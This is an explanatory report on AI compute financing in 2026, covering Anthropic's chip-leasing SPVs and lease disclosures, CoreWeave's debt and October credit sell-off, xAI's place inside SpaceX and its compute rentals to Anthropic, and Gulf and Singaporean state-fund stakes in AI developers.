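American accounting rules make a company add an SPV's assets and debts to its own if it directs the activities that most affect the SPV's results and also must absorb significant losses or is entitled to significant gains. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* explains how the June deal divides these roles by contract. Anthropic uses the chips, but Atlas owns the SPV, and Broadcom and the lenders would bear most of its losses. The debt in such an arrangement normally stays on the SPV's books. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*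 reports that none of the companies involved wanted to own the hardware.

Anthropic still has to record a liability when each lease begins, equal to the present value of the rent it has promised. Anthropic's equipment leases run for five years, and neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. If the rent covers nearly the whole cost of the chips, Anthropic's lease liability for the racks it has received should be nearly as large as the SPV's debt on them.

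The obligation stays off Anthropic's balance sheet only until the racks arrive. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the same six months.

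A careful reader of Anthropic's prospectus can learn a good deal about these leases:

- Rent on the Broadcom equipment comes to about $161.2 billion before interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.
- About $125.2 billion of that appears to be a later and larger TPU lease. The remaining $36 billion is close to the $35.3 billion that the June SPV raised, so it is probably that SPV's rent.
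- Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, $265.6 billion at the end of June, exclude equipment leases. Someone who looked only at that figure would miss the Broadcom deals altogether.
- Certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once, so a missed payment could quickly become a demand for tens of billions of dollars.

The other companies' accounts are less helpful. Broadcom discloses the $29 billion cap but refers to Anthropic only as "a customer" and to Apollo as "an investor partner" in its note on the guarantee. Google includes its TPU sales in a $462.3 billion cloud backlog without naming the buyers. Apollo's insurers report their holdings by type of security rather than by borrower. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that every company followed the rules, but that outsiders still had to combine several companies' filings to understand one loan. None of those filings includes an estimate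 of the chips' resale value.

### Meta's stronger credit

Morgan Stanley arranged both this deal and the financing of Meta's Hyperion campus. Hyperion's "Beignet" bonds traded close to the price of Meta's own debt, 董 reports. Meta can pay its rent and its guarantee from advertising revenue even if its AI projects earn nothing. Anthropic could not offer lenders that kind of security, so they turned to its supplier, Broadcom. But Broadcom's income depends partly on Anthropic, and Broadcom has stated that Anthropic's use of TPU capacity depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

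Meta, the stronger company, may report a smaller share of its lease obligations than Anthropic. Meta can leave the optional years of its Hyperion lease out of its accounts for now. Anthropic has signed for the full five years of its chip leases, so nearly the whole cost should appear on its balance sheet once the racks arrive.

### Why the losses could come slowly

Hepp estimates that a severe AI slump would cause $60 billion to $140 billion in credit losses, but he argues that AI lenders are less exposed to a run than the banks that failed in 2008. Those banks had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and they collapsed within days when their own lenders refused to renew it. Many AI lenders use money that investors have agreed to leave in place for years. Their loans rarely trade, and they can renegotiate privately with a troubled SPV. Hepp expects losses to appear gradually,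 through delayed projects, lower valuations and failed refinancings.

His argument fits the June deal well. Athene's customers usually pay a penalty to withdraw early, and the SPV's debt is matched to a five-year lease, so the SPV does not have to find new lenders every few months. Renegotiation could also keep the chips running in Anthropic's data centres while the lenders worked out who would take the loss.

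Patient lenders help a company less if it still needs to borrow. The June lenders provide their money in stages, and loan agreements commonly let lenders withhold further money after a default. Anthropic could then lose racks it had planned to use, even before anyone recorded a loss on those already delivered. Other developers could be affected within months, even if they had never missed a payment, because each new generation of chips needs new loans, and the same lenders and guarantor might not be willing to back them.

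## CoreWeave's loss of lenders' confidence in October 2026

In October 2026 many investors lost confidence that CoreWeave would repay its unsecured bonds, which had been one of its main sources of money. CoreWeave is a neocloud that rents computing to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and at the time its customers wanted more than it could supply. It has to keep raising new money because it is still building much of the capacity it has sold. By contrast, the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic arranged its loans in advance and matched them to a five-year lease.

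### Long leases and shorter contracts

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a crypto miner and later switched its chips to cloud computing. It now buys AI chips, mostly with borrowed money, and commits to space in other companies' data centres for 15 years or more. It rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods, The Business Times explains. Some investors compare it to WeWork, which took long leases on offices and sublet them for short terms, but CoreWeave rejects the comparison. Meta has committed $35 billion through 2032 and OpenAI about $22 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*

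In August 2026 CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, backed by customer contracts that last about three years on average. It said the contracts behind its earlier loans of this kind had lasted as long as the debt. The timeline below combines the August loan with a 15-year commitment to a building.

| | Years 1 to 3 | Years 4 and 5 | Years 6 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
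| Customers | Pay under their first contracts | Pay only if they renew or CoreWeave replaces them | Pay only if they renew or CoreWeave replaces them |
| Chip loan | Repayments due | Repayments still due | Paid off |
| Building | Rent due | Rent due | Rent due |
| Chips | New | Ageing | Probably need replacing, with new loans |

CoreWeave currently benefits from this mismatch. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told investors in early December that older chips were renting for 30 to 50 percent more than under their original contracts, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. About 130,000 chips will come up for new contracts in 2027. If rental prices fell, CoreWeave would earn less from each chip but owe the same rent and loan repayments.

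CoreWeave puts the chips for each group of contracts into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which borrows against them. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines seven of these loan agreements and finds that customers' payments go first to each SPV's own lenders. The newest loan covers at most 70 percent of the equipment's cost, so the parent company would have to supply at least $3 billion for $10 billion of equipment. Borrowing $3 billion would cost about $300 million a year at July's bond yield of about 10 percent, and $540 million at 18 percent, the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds in early December.

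CoreWeave's total debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $14.5 billion in unsecured bonds and convertible notes issued by the parent company. The parent also guarantees most of the loans taken out by its special-purpose vehicles (SPVs).

### From July to December

CoreWeave's shares reached their 2026 high of $137.98 on 6 May, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). In August the company raised its forecast for the year's capital spending by $4 billion, to between $35 billion and $39 billion. By mid-October the price of one of its five-year bonds had fallen 16 percent since July, and the bond's yield had risen from 10 percent to 15 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026). A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current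 price, so it rises when the price falls.

The sell-off worsened in mid-October. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent on 14 October, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. The next day, the price of credit default swaps on its debt implied a more than 60 percent chance that it would default within five years.

Reuters' *Why CoreWeave is in the crosshairs of the AI scare* traces the slump to hyperscalers' reports, which hinted at data-centre delays and slower growth in capital spending. Leaks from Anthropic's meetings with investors added to the doubts by revealing that its revenue growth had slowed from 140 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Rising interest rates had been hurting indebted companies for months, but they don't explain the slump's timing. The yield on ten-year US government bonds barely moved on 14 October, according to ABC Money's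 *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026).

During the October sell-off, The Business Times put CoreWeave's liabilities at $72 billion. The company's third-quarter results, published in November, showed that they had already reached $87.4 billion by 30 September, against $4 billion of shareholders' equity (Protos, *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early*, 2026). About $47 billion of the liabilities was debt. Chief executive Michael Intrator told staff that the company's order backlog more than covered its debts. The backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September, but this is future revenue, and CoreWeave must first pay for the chips, buildings and electricity needed to earn it. In the third quarter, the company made an operating profit of $207 million and paid $846 million in net interest (CoreWeave, 2026).

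Those results lifted the shares on 11 November, but the shares fell again after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, closing at about $39.50 on 20 November. They rose 22 percent, to $48.33, when he returned on 23 November.

The bonds had not recovered by late November, when the swap price reached new highs and bonds due in 2032 traded below 75 cents on the dollar, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was about 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. *CoreWeave Aktie* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 12.7 percent to $47.66 that day, and *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* puts the yield on its 2031 bonds at close to 18 percent at one point.

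### Reading a default probability from a swap price

As with SoftBank's swaps, dividing the swap price by the share of their money that lenders expect to lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default, *h*. The chance of default within five years is then 1 − *e*^(−5*h*), where *e* is about 2.718. This is lower than five times *h* because a company that defaults in the first year cannot default again in the second.

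The highest price Bloomberg reported for 15 October was 1,194.5 basis points, or 11.945 percent of the insured sum per year. Assuming lenders would recover 40 percent of their money in a default, *h* is 19.9 percent and the five-year chance of default is 63 percent. CNBC's later price that day, 10.38 percent, gives a 58 percent chance. ABC Money notes that such differences are normal because dealers trade swaps privately rather than on an exchange.

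The implied chance of default also depends on how much bondholders are assumed to recover. At Bloomberg's price, it would be 53 percent with a recovery of 20 percent, and 78 percent with a recovery of 60 percent. The usual calculation assumes 40 percent, but CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders could well recover less, because the SPVs' lenders have first claim on the chips. If so, the usual calculation overstates the chance of default.

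Sellers may also demand an unusually large reward for carrying CoreWeave's risk, because they would probably have to pay out during an AI slump, when their other investments were also losing money. If that reward made up a third of Bloomberg's price, the implied chance of default would be just under half. Lenders rushing to insure their loans can push the price up further.

Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket were less worried. In November they put the chance of CoreWeave going bankrupt by 2029 at 28 percent, Protos reports. A 60 percent chance over five years is equivalent to about 42 percent over three, if the risk is the same each year. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a company can miss a payment without going bankrupt. Even 28 percent is high for a company that expects to need loans for years.

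### Lenders still trusted Meta

CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply when a loan was tied to a stronger company. In early December it offered investors a $4.3 billion loan secured on chips that will serve Meta, and they placed more than $8 billion of orders, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). CoreWeave pays about 3 percentage points above a benchmark rate on that loan, compared with 5.5 points on the August loan, which is backed by a wider mix of customers. Huang had said in October that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, which was reasonable for loans like the one tied to Meta but wrong for the parent's bonds.

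On 10 November CoreWeave said it would issue no more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027, the clearest change in borrowing plans to follow the sell-off. It now intends to rely on SPV loans, credit from equipment suppliers, its own cash flow and customers' advance payments, and the parent company would raise less than $5 billion of new money.

This plan leaves CoreWeave little room for setbacks. The company has to repay $10.97 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.18 billion it expected three months earlier. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that, at the third quarter's pace, 43 to 62 percent of the $10.97 billion would fall outside the SPV loans. The parent would therefore have to repay or refinance about $5 billion to $7 billion, in addition to paying its share of new equipment.

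### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell through 13 April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, according to Tomás in *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave’s unused cloud capacity*. The agreement protected CoreWeave against a shortage of customers, which was not its problem in October 2026. It could also end when CoreWeave needed it most, because Nvidia can withdraw if CoreWeave breaches the agreement or enters insolvency proceedings that last more than 90 days, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA to Buy CoreWeave's Unused Capacity* explains.

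Nvidia does not appear to be buying capacity under the deal. MarketBeat reports that Agrawal said in December that CoreWeave had "fully interrupted" the contract and given the capacity to other customers. It is unclear whether Nvidia bought any earlier, or would have to start buying if those customers left.

Nvidia has also lost money on its CoreWeave shares. It bought $2 billion of them in January 2026 at $87.20 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia invests an additional $2 billion in CoreWeave* (2026). At the price on 4 December, it had lost about $900 million on that purchase, a small loss for a company of its size.

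In July 2026 Nvidia began offering similar support to other neoclouds. It commits to pay for part of a data centre's capacity and takes a share of the revenue above a minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of these companies to rent its chips only to customers it approved, and that it preferred several small AI companies to one large one. Nvidia denied pausing the scheme, according to *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* in Tom's Hardware. If the Journal is right, guarantees that help neoclouds borrow could also make it harder for frontier developers to rent from them.

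### Other neoclouds and Oracle

Other neoclouds' shares fell along with CoreWeave's. Nebius and Iren each lost at least 40 percent of their market value between 6 October and early November, according to finanzen.at's *CoreWeave Answered the Biggest Question About AI Stocks* (2026). Yields on Nebius's and TeraWulf's bonds rose. The ten listed neoclouds together owe about $100 billion, three times their annual revenue, and only two make a profit, Hindustan Times reports. They issued $57 billion of that debt in 2026.

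Oracle has borrowed $169 billion, and the price of insuring its debt rose about 10 percent in a week, to 2.82 percent a year. With a 40 percent recovery, that implies a 21 percent chance of default over five years. But Oracle had troubles of its own:

- **Texas and Wisconsin.** Some of a $38 billion loan for two data-centre sites has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar or less. Slow approval of a power grid has probably delayed the Wisconsin site until at least 2029, a year before the debt is due.
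- **New Mexico.** Some of an $18 billion debt has sold for about 80 cents on the dollar, and Oracle is struggling to get state permits for enough power.

These sites are meant to supply OpenAI, so delays there could leave OpenAI with less computing capacity even if CoreWeave thrived. Losses could also spread from Oracle through forced bond sales. Jim Reid, a market strategist cited by UA.News, warned that a downgrade from BBB could force investors who are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt to sell Oracle's bonds.

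Most of these falls look like the result of a shared shock. Neoclouds all depend on borrowing and on demand for AI, so bad news about either would hurt them even if CoreWeave did not exist. CoreWeave's good results in November also lifted its rivals' shares, which suggests that investors use it as a guide to the sector.

CoreWeave's own losses could also spread. James Athey, a bond manager at Marlborough, told Reuters that the same kinds of investors hold all these assets in the same portfolios. A fund that lost money on CoreWeave might therefore sell Oracle's bonds to raise cash. Rising yields alone cannot show that this happened, because lenders would also demand higher returns if they had become more doubtful about AI.

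Shared lenders could also pass losses on to developers. KSL's *Private credit roundup* reports that Blackstone anchored an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave in March. Blackstone also lends against Anthropic's chips, and it joined October's $63 billion deal for more of them despite CoreWeave's troubles.

### What reached the developers

CoreWeave's figures show no loss of computing capacity for its customers. It added more than 200 megawatts in the third quarter, bringing its total to over 1.7 gigawatts, and still expected to have more than 1.85 gigawatts by the end of the year. A delay to one customer's project might not show up in these totals. In 2025, long before its bonds collapsed, CoreWeave was late with a data centre for OpenAI in Denton, Texas, according to XTB's *From Euphoria to Correction* (2025).

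If CoreWeave ran out of money, machines already in use would probably be safer than planned ones. The SPVs' lenders need customers to keep paying, so they have good reason to keep the chips running. New capacity also needs the parent's money. Reuters' *Why CoreWeave's troubles are rattling the AI boom* warns that a funding squeeze could force neoclouds to cut back their expansion, leaving customers with less computing than they expected.

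CoreWeave raised its prices before lenders lost confidence in October. It charged 25 percent more from July and added another 10 percent later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Together the increases come to 37.5 percent. A shortage of computing capacity explains them better than the loss of confidence does.

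Customers' advance payments are a more direct link between CoreWeave's finances and developers. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that these payments came to $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than the company's operating cash flow. CoreWeave expects another $9 billion within three months, but its announcement does not name the customers. Some customers pay for their whole contract upfront, which amounts to lending CoreWeave money. If it failed before delivering, they could lose both the money and the computing. CoreWeave was already asking for advance payments before October, but giving up unsecured bonds makes it more dependent on them. This could favour customers with plenty of cash, such as Meta, over developers that are short of it.

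Investors had also worried that weaker growth would make Anthropic and OpenAI postpone their stock-market listings. Anthropic went ahead in November.

By December OpenAI had become a risk to CoreWeave. Its contracts make up about a sixth of CoreWeave's backlog, according to *CoreWeave Aktie*, and investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for all the computing it had ordered. There is no sign that OpenAI has missed a payment, but even a renegotiation could hurt CoreWeave. Under at least one of CoreWeave's SPV loans, repayments stay the same when a customer's contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree to lower them. CoreWeave would have to cover the difference from money it needs for new capacity, including capacity it has promised to other developers.

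## xAI inside SpaceX: one founder's linked companies

Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, took over xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. xAI had large losses, but the takeover meant it did not have to persuade lenders that it could carry its own debts, as CoreWeave had to. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June, which gave xAI access to much more money and exposed SpaceX's new shareholders to xAI's losses. SpaceX has also become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing, so xAI and Anthropic now depend on each other even though they are rivals.

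### From Twitter to SpaceX

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X. Banks lent about $13 billion of the price, and X itself had to repay them. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and on 28 March 2025 xAI took over X by issuing new shares. In that deal, he valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt.

SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, again by issuing shares, in a deal that Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) values at $1.25 trillion. According to press reports at the time, SpaceX accounted for $1 trillion of this and xAI for $250 billion. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, worth about $75. SpaceX later split each of its shares into five. At the $135 a share it expected to charge in its listing, each original xAI share would have been worth about $97.

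Musk controlled both sides of each merger, so the prices did not come from hard bargaining. Outside investors had valued xAI at about $230 billion in January 2026, which makes $250 billion look like a reasonable market price. It is less clear whether xAI was worth a fifth of the merged company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the AI business, including X, brought in 17 percent of the merged company's 2025 revenue and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Rockets and satellites together made an operating profit of $3.8 billion.

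xAI's shareholders included Gulf state funds and two of Musk's other companies. SpaceX reportedly invested $2 billion in July 2025, and Tesla, his electric-car company, agreed to invest $2 billion in January 2026. At the merger prices, Tesla's investment became a stake of less than 0.2 percent in SpaceX.

### The debts that came along

xAI and X were private companies, so the figures below come from press reports and company announcements.

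| Debt | Amount | What the lenders could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Loans for the Twitter purchase | About $13 billion in October 2022 | X's assets and income |
| xAI's bonds and loans | $5 billion in mid-2025, much of it at 12.5 percent | xAI's assets and income |
| Valor Compute Infrastructure, a chip-leasing vehicle | Up to $12.5 billion, planned in October 2025 alongside $7.5 billion of shares | The chips and xAI's rent |

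The vehicle that leases chips to xAI resembles the one that leases chips to Anthropic. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder had long sat on SpaceX's board, set up the xAI vehicle to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. The chips are for Colossus II, xAI's second data centre in Memphis. Nvidia reportedly agreed to invest up to $2 billion in the vehicle, which would return the money to Nvidia as payment for chips.

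X had become a weaker borrower since Musk bought it. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that X and xAI together had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone had in the quarter before the purchase.

In March 2026 the group was preparing to repay about $17.5 billion of X's and xAI's debt, according to press reports. SpaceX signed an unsecured bridge loan that month, which probably supplied the money. The new lenders can seek repayment from the whole of SpaceX, including its satellite profits, while the old lenders had depended on X or xAI to pay them.

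Reporters had already uncovered the Twitter loans, xAI's bonds and the chip vehicle. The prospectus added what Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* calls the first audited public look at the merged company. The company had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March 2026. At least some of this seems to have financed chips, because SpaceX gives chip financing as one reason for its higher interest costs. Its cash had fallen from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in three months.

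SpaceX also disclosed that lenders had waived "certain specified defaults" on its main credit line when it signed the bridge loan. It owed nothing on that line at the time, so it cannot have missed a repayment. The defaults were more likely breaches of other terms, perhaps related to taking on xAI's debts.

### How SpaceX shields xAI, and at what cost

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business, is profitable, but in 2025 it did not produce enough money to fund xAI. The table shows adjusted EBITDA, a rough measure of earnings before interest, tax and investment, minus capital spending.

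| 2025, $ billion | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink and other connectivity | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Rockets | 0.7 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
| AI, including X | −1.2 | 12.7 | −14.0 |
| Whole company | 6.6 | 20.7 | −14.2 |

The rocket business used up Starlink's surplus and left nothing for AI, so xAI's main protection is SpaceX's ability to raise money. SpaceX expected its listing to bring in about $74.4 billion after costs and named AI computing as the first use, so investors who bought the shares for the rocket business were also paying for xAI's chips.

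This protection worked in October 2026, when investors were losing confidence in CoreWeave. SpaceX reported its results on 20 October, and its shares rose even though it also rents out Nvidia chips. Its AI unit had become profitable, and the company had $51.0 billion of net cash, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*.

SpaceX could spend that cash quickly. AI took $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending that quarter, according to Sriram (2026), *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. SpaceX planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the next quarter. If its operations brought in no more cash than before, that spending would use up at least half of its net cash in three months. Revenue is growing fast, so it should use less than that, but Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more money within six months. If investors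 refused to provide it, the rocket and satellite businesses would have to compete with AI for the remaining cash.

Problems in SpaceX's space businesses could also affect xAI. SpaceX remains free to move spending between its businesses. If regulators grounded its new rocket, Starship, or if Starlink's income fell, SpaceX could cut xAI's budget without asking any outside investor.

### Links through Musk himself

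Losses can spread between Musk's companies even when one doesn't own another, because he sells or borrows against his shares in one to support another. In 2022 he sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares, largely to pay for Twitter. Tesla's share price fell by about two-thirds that year, though rising interest rates and worries about demand also hurt it. He has pledged other Tesla shares as collateral for personal loans, and a margin call could force him to sell shares in SpaceX. Tesla's rules have capped such loans at $3.5 billion, which is small compared with his wealth.

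Tesla and SpaceX may merge. Musk confirmed in October that directors of both companies were studying the idea, although Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* says Tesla described its committee's task more loosely, as exploring a deeper relationship. Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, cites a Financial Times report that the companies would pay in shares, so the deal need not add debt. SpaceX's American defence contracts and Tesla's dependence on China could each lead regulators to object.

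A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would need the approval of both companies' independent committees, both boards and holders of half of all Tesla's shares, according to IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal*. Musk cannot take part in the talks. The article puts SpaceX's value at about $2 trillion and Tesla's at about $1.5 trillion. At those values, Tesla's shareholders would own about 43 percent of the combined company, and their exposure to xAI, now tiny, would become one of their largest risks.

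### Renting computing power to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train Grok, and then part of Colossus II. The contracts covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic announced the partnership on 6 May, but the price was not public until SpaceX published its prospectus two weeks later. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, for a total of nearly $45 billion.

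Very little of that sum was certain. Musk wrote on X that the deal was "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", and Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* concluded that it was in effect a six-month rental. SpaceX's amended prospectus of 3 June said either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, which also makes about six months. Musk's wording, taken literally, would mean nine. SpaceX could therefore count on at most $7.5 billion or $11.25 billion, depending on which version was right.

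The two companies have since enlarged the deal several times.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Maximum total | Nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | After three months | January or March 2027, depending on the contract |
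| Notice | 90 days, by either side | 90 days, by either side |

Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports the new terms from Anthropic's prospectus. If one side gave notice on the earliest possible dates, the contracts would end between late April and late June 2027. From December onward, SpaceX can be sure of roughly $15 billion to $22 billion.

Anthropic's original rent would probably take nearly a year to cover the cost of the computing equipment. That is longer than either version of the guaranteed term, so SpaceX was relying on Anthropic to stay or on finding another customer. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for computing equipment works out to about $28 million per megawatt, and the capacity Anthropic first rented probably drew about 500 megawatts, which would put the equipment at about $14 billion. A widely quoted calculation gives a payback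 of under a month, but it uses a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which almost certainly leaves out the chips. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* found that figure, for the first Colossus II clusters, in a draft prospectus, and SpaceX removed it from the public version.

Each side's right to leave is most useful when leaving would hurt the other most. In a slump, Anthropic could drop SpaceX first, because Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable. SpaceX would then lose its biggest tenant just as rental prices fell. In a shortage, SpaceX could demand a higher price or take the chips back for Grok. It told investors that the contracts let it reclaim capacity for its own projects. SpaceX says a new 100-megawatt data centre normally takes about two years to build, so Anthropic could replace the capacity within 90 days only by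 renting it from someone else.

Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That is about $5 billion, equal to two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue and well above SpaceX's total operating profit of $2.8 billion. About half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter may therefore have gone to a company that also develops a competing model.

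This makes SpaceX vulnerable if investors stop funding Anthropic, because it could lose the income that now helps pay for Grok. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that some computing customers may need outside capital to pay their bills. Google is also exposed, since it owns shares in both companies and reportedly pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for computing.

A quarrel between Musk and Anthropic could also end the contracts. In February Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. By May he had met its leaders and was "impressed", HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports. In November an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested that the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the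 opposite, according to Infobae. Neither company is known to have given notice.

### Control and safety

Musk held 85.1 percent of SpaceX's votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and expected to hold 82.4 percent afterwards with about 46 percent of the shares. Most of his shares carry ten votes each. About a fifth of all the votes come from shares he can vote now but has not yet earned. To keep those shares, he must meet targets for SpaceX's market value and either settle a million people on Mars or build enormous data centres away from Earth, none of which concerns AI safety.

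SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors, because Elon Musk controls it. A developer that is short of money may have to offer new investors votes or board seats, but Musk can raise tens of billions of dollars and still decide who runs xAI. That protects Grok's safety policy from impatient investors, but it also means that no other shareholder could force him to delay a dangerous model.

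Investors cannot tell from the prospectus how much SpaceX spends on AI safety. Research and development in the AI business rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025. SpaceX attributes the increase mainly to chips, computing infrastructure and staff, and gives no separate figure for safety. It says only that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI.

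xAI had published a framework for managing severe AI risks in August 2025, but the prospectus treats safety largely as a legal and commercial risk. SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit or abusive material and attract regulators. It was already facing investigations and lawsuits over claims that people had used its AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and of children. It also warned that new AI laws could delay or halt releases.

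Penalties for such failures could reach the satellite business. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X, although SpaceX did not own X at the time and the two companies were connected mainly through Musk. Now that SpaceX owns both X and Grok, a court would have a much simpler reason to pursue Starlink's assets.

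## Gulf and Singaporean state funds during the 2026 war

Some of the governments that helped finance xAI also own shares in its rivals. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has stakes in xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and state-backed investors from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore own shares in at least one of the three. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated by attacking its Gulf neighbours and closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil. The Gulf states lost income and faced new costs at home while OpenAI and Anthropic were raising record sums, but none of these funds is known to have cut or delayed an investment in a frontier developer.

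### Who owns what

MGX has the broadest holdings, which makes the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the Gulf state most exposed to private AI developers, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The table lists the main known stakes.

| Investor | Developer | What it bought | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | New shares in February and May 2026, and more at the listing | Not disclosed |
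| MGX | OpenAI | Existing shares in October 2025, and new shares in several rounds | Not disclosed |
| MGX | xAI | New shares in January 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | FTX's shares in 2024 | $500 million |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic | New shares in September 2025 | Not disclosed |
| QIA | xAI | Shares, before the SpaceX merger | Not disclosed |
| HUMAIN, backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) | xAI | Shares in early 2026 | Reportedly $3 billion |
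| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | New shares in three rounds | Over $4.5 billion |

An MGX spokesperson put its paper gain on Anthropic at roughly $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at that price, so MGX must own at least 1.1 percent of the company. The next day the shares fell to about $88.90, which reduced the gain by at least $1.7 billion.

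That gain is hard to reconcile with what MGX was reportedly planning to invest. In February it was considering putting "hundreds of millions" of dollars into Anthropic, according to ServerNews' *MGX из ОАЭ готова вложить сотни миллионов долларов в Anthropic* (2026). Even $900 million invested at February's price would have gained only about $2.5 billion by the listing. MGX may have invested far more, since it co-led the February round. Varghese (2026) notes in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX already held a stake before then. MGX may also be including in the gain the shares that Mubadala bought from FTX's estate, which would have gained almost $16 billion if Mubadala had kept them all. If the MGX and Mubadala holdings are separate, the two funds together own at least 2 percent of Anthropic.

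MGX's investment in OpenAI has a clearer upper limit. In March 2026 it co-led the final $10 billion or so of OpenAI's funding round with four other firms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised $110 billion of the $122 billion total, so MGX and all the other investors together put in about $12 billion. MGX's purchase in October 2025 gave OpenAI no cash because the sellers were employees and early investors, according to Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* (2025).

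More is known about GIC's stake, though much of the information comes from unnamed sources. GIC owns about 1 percent of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). At the listing price of $83 a share, the stake was worth about $15 billion, more than three times what GIC had paid.

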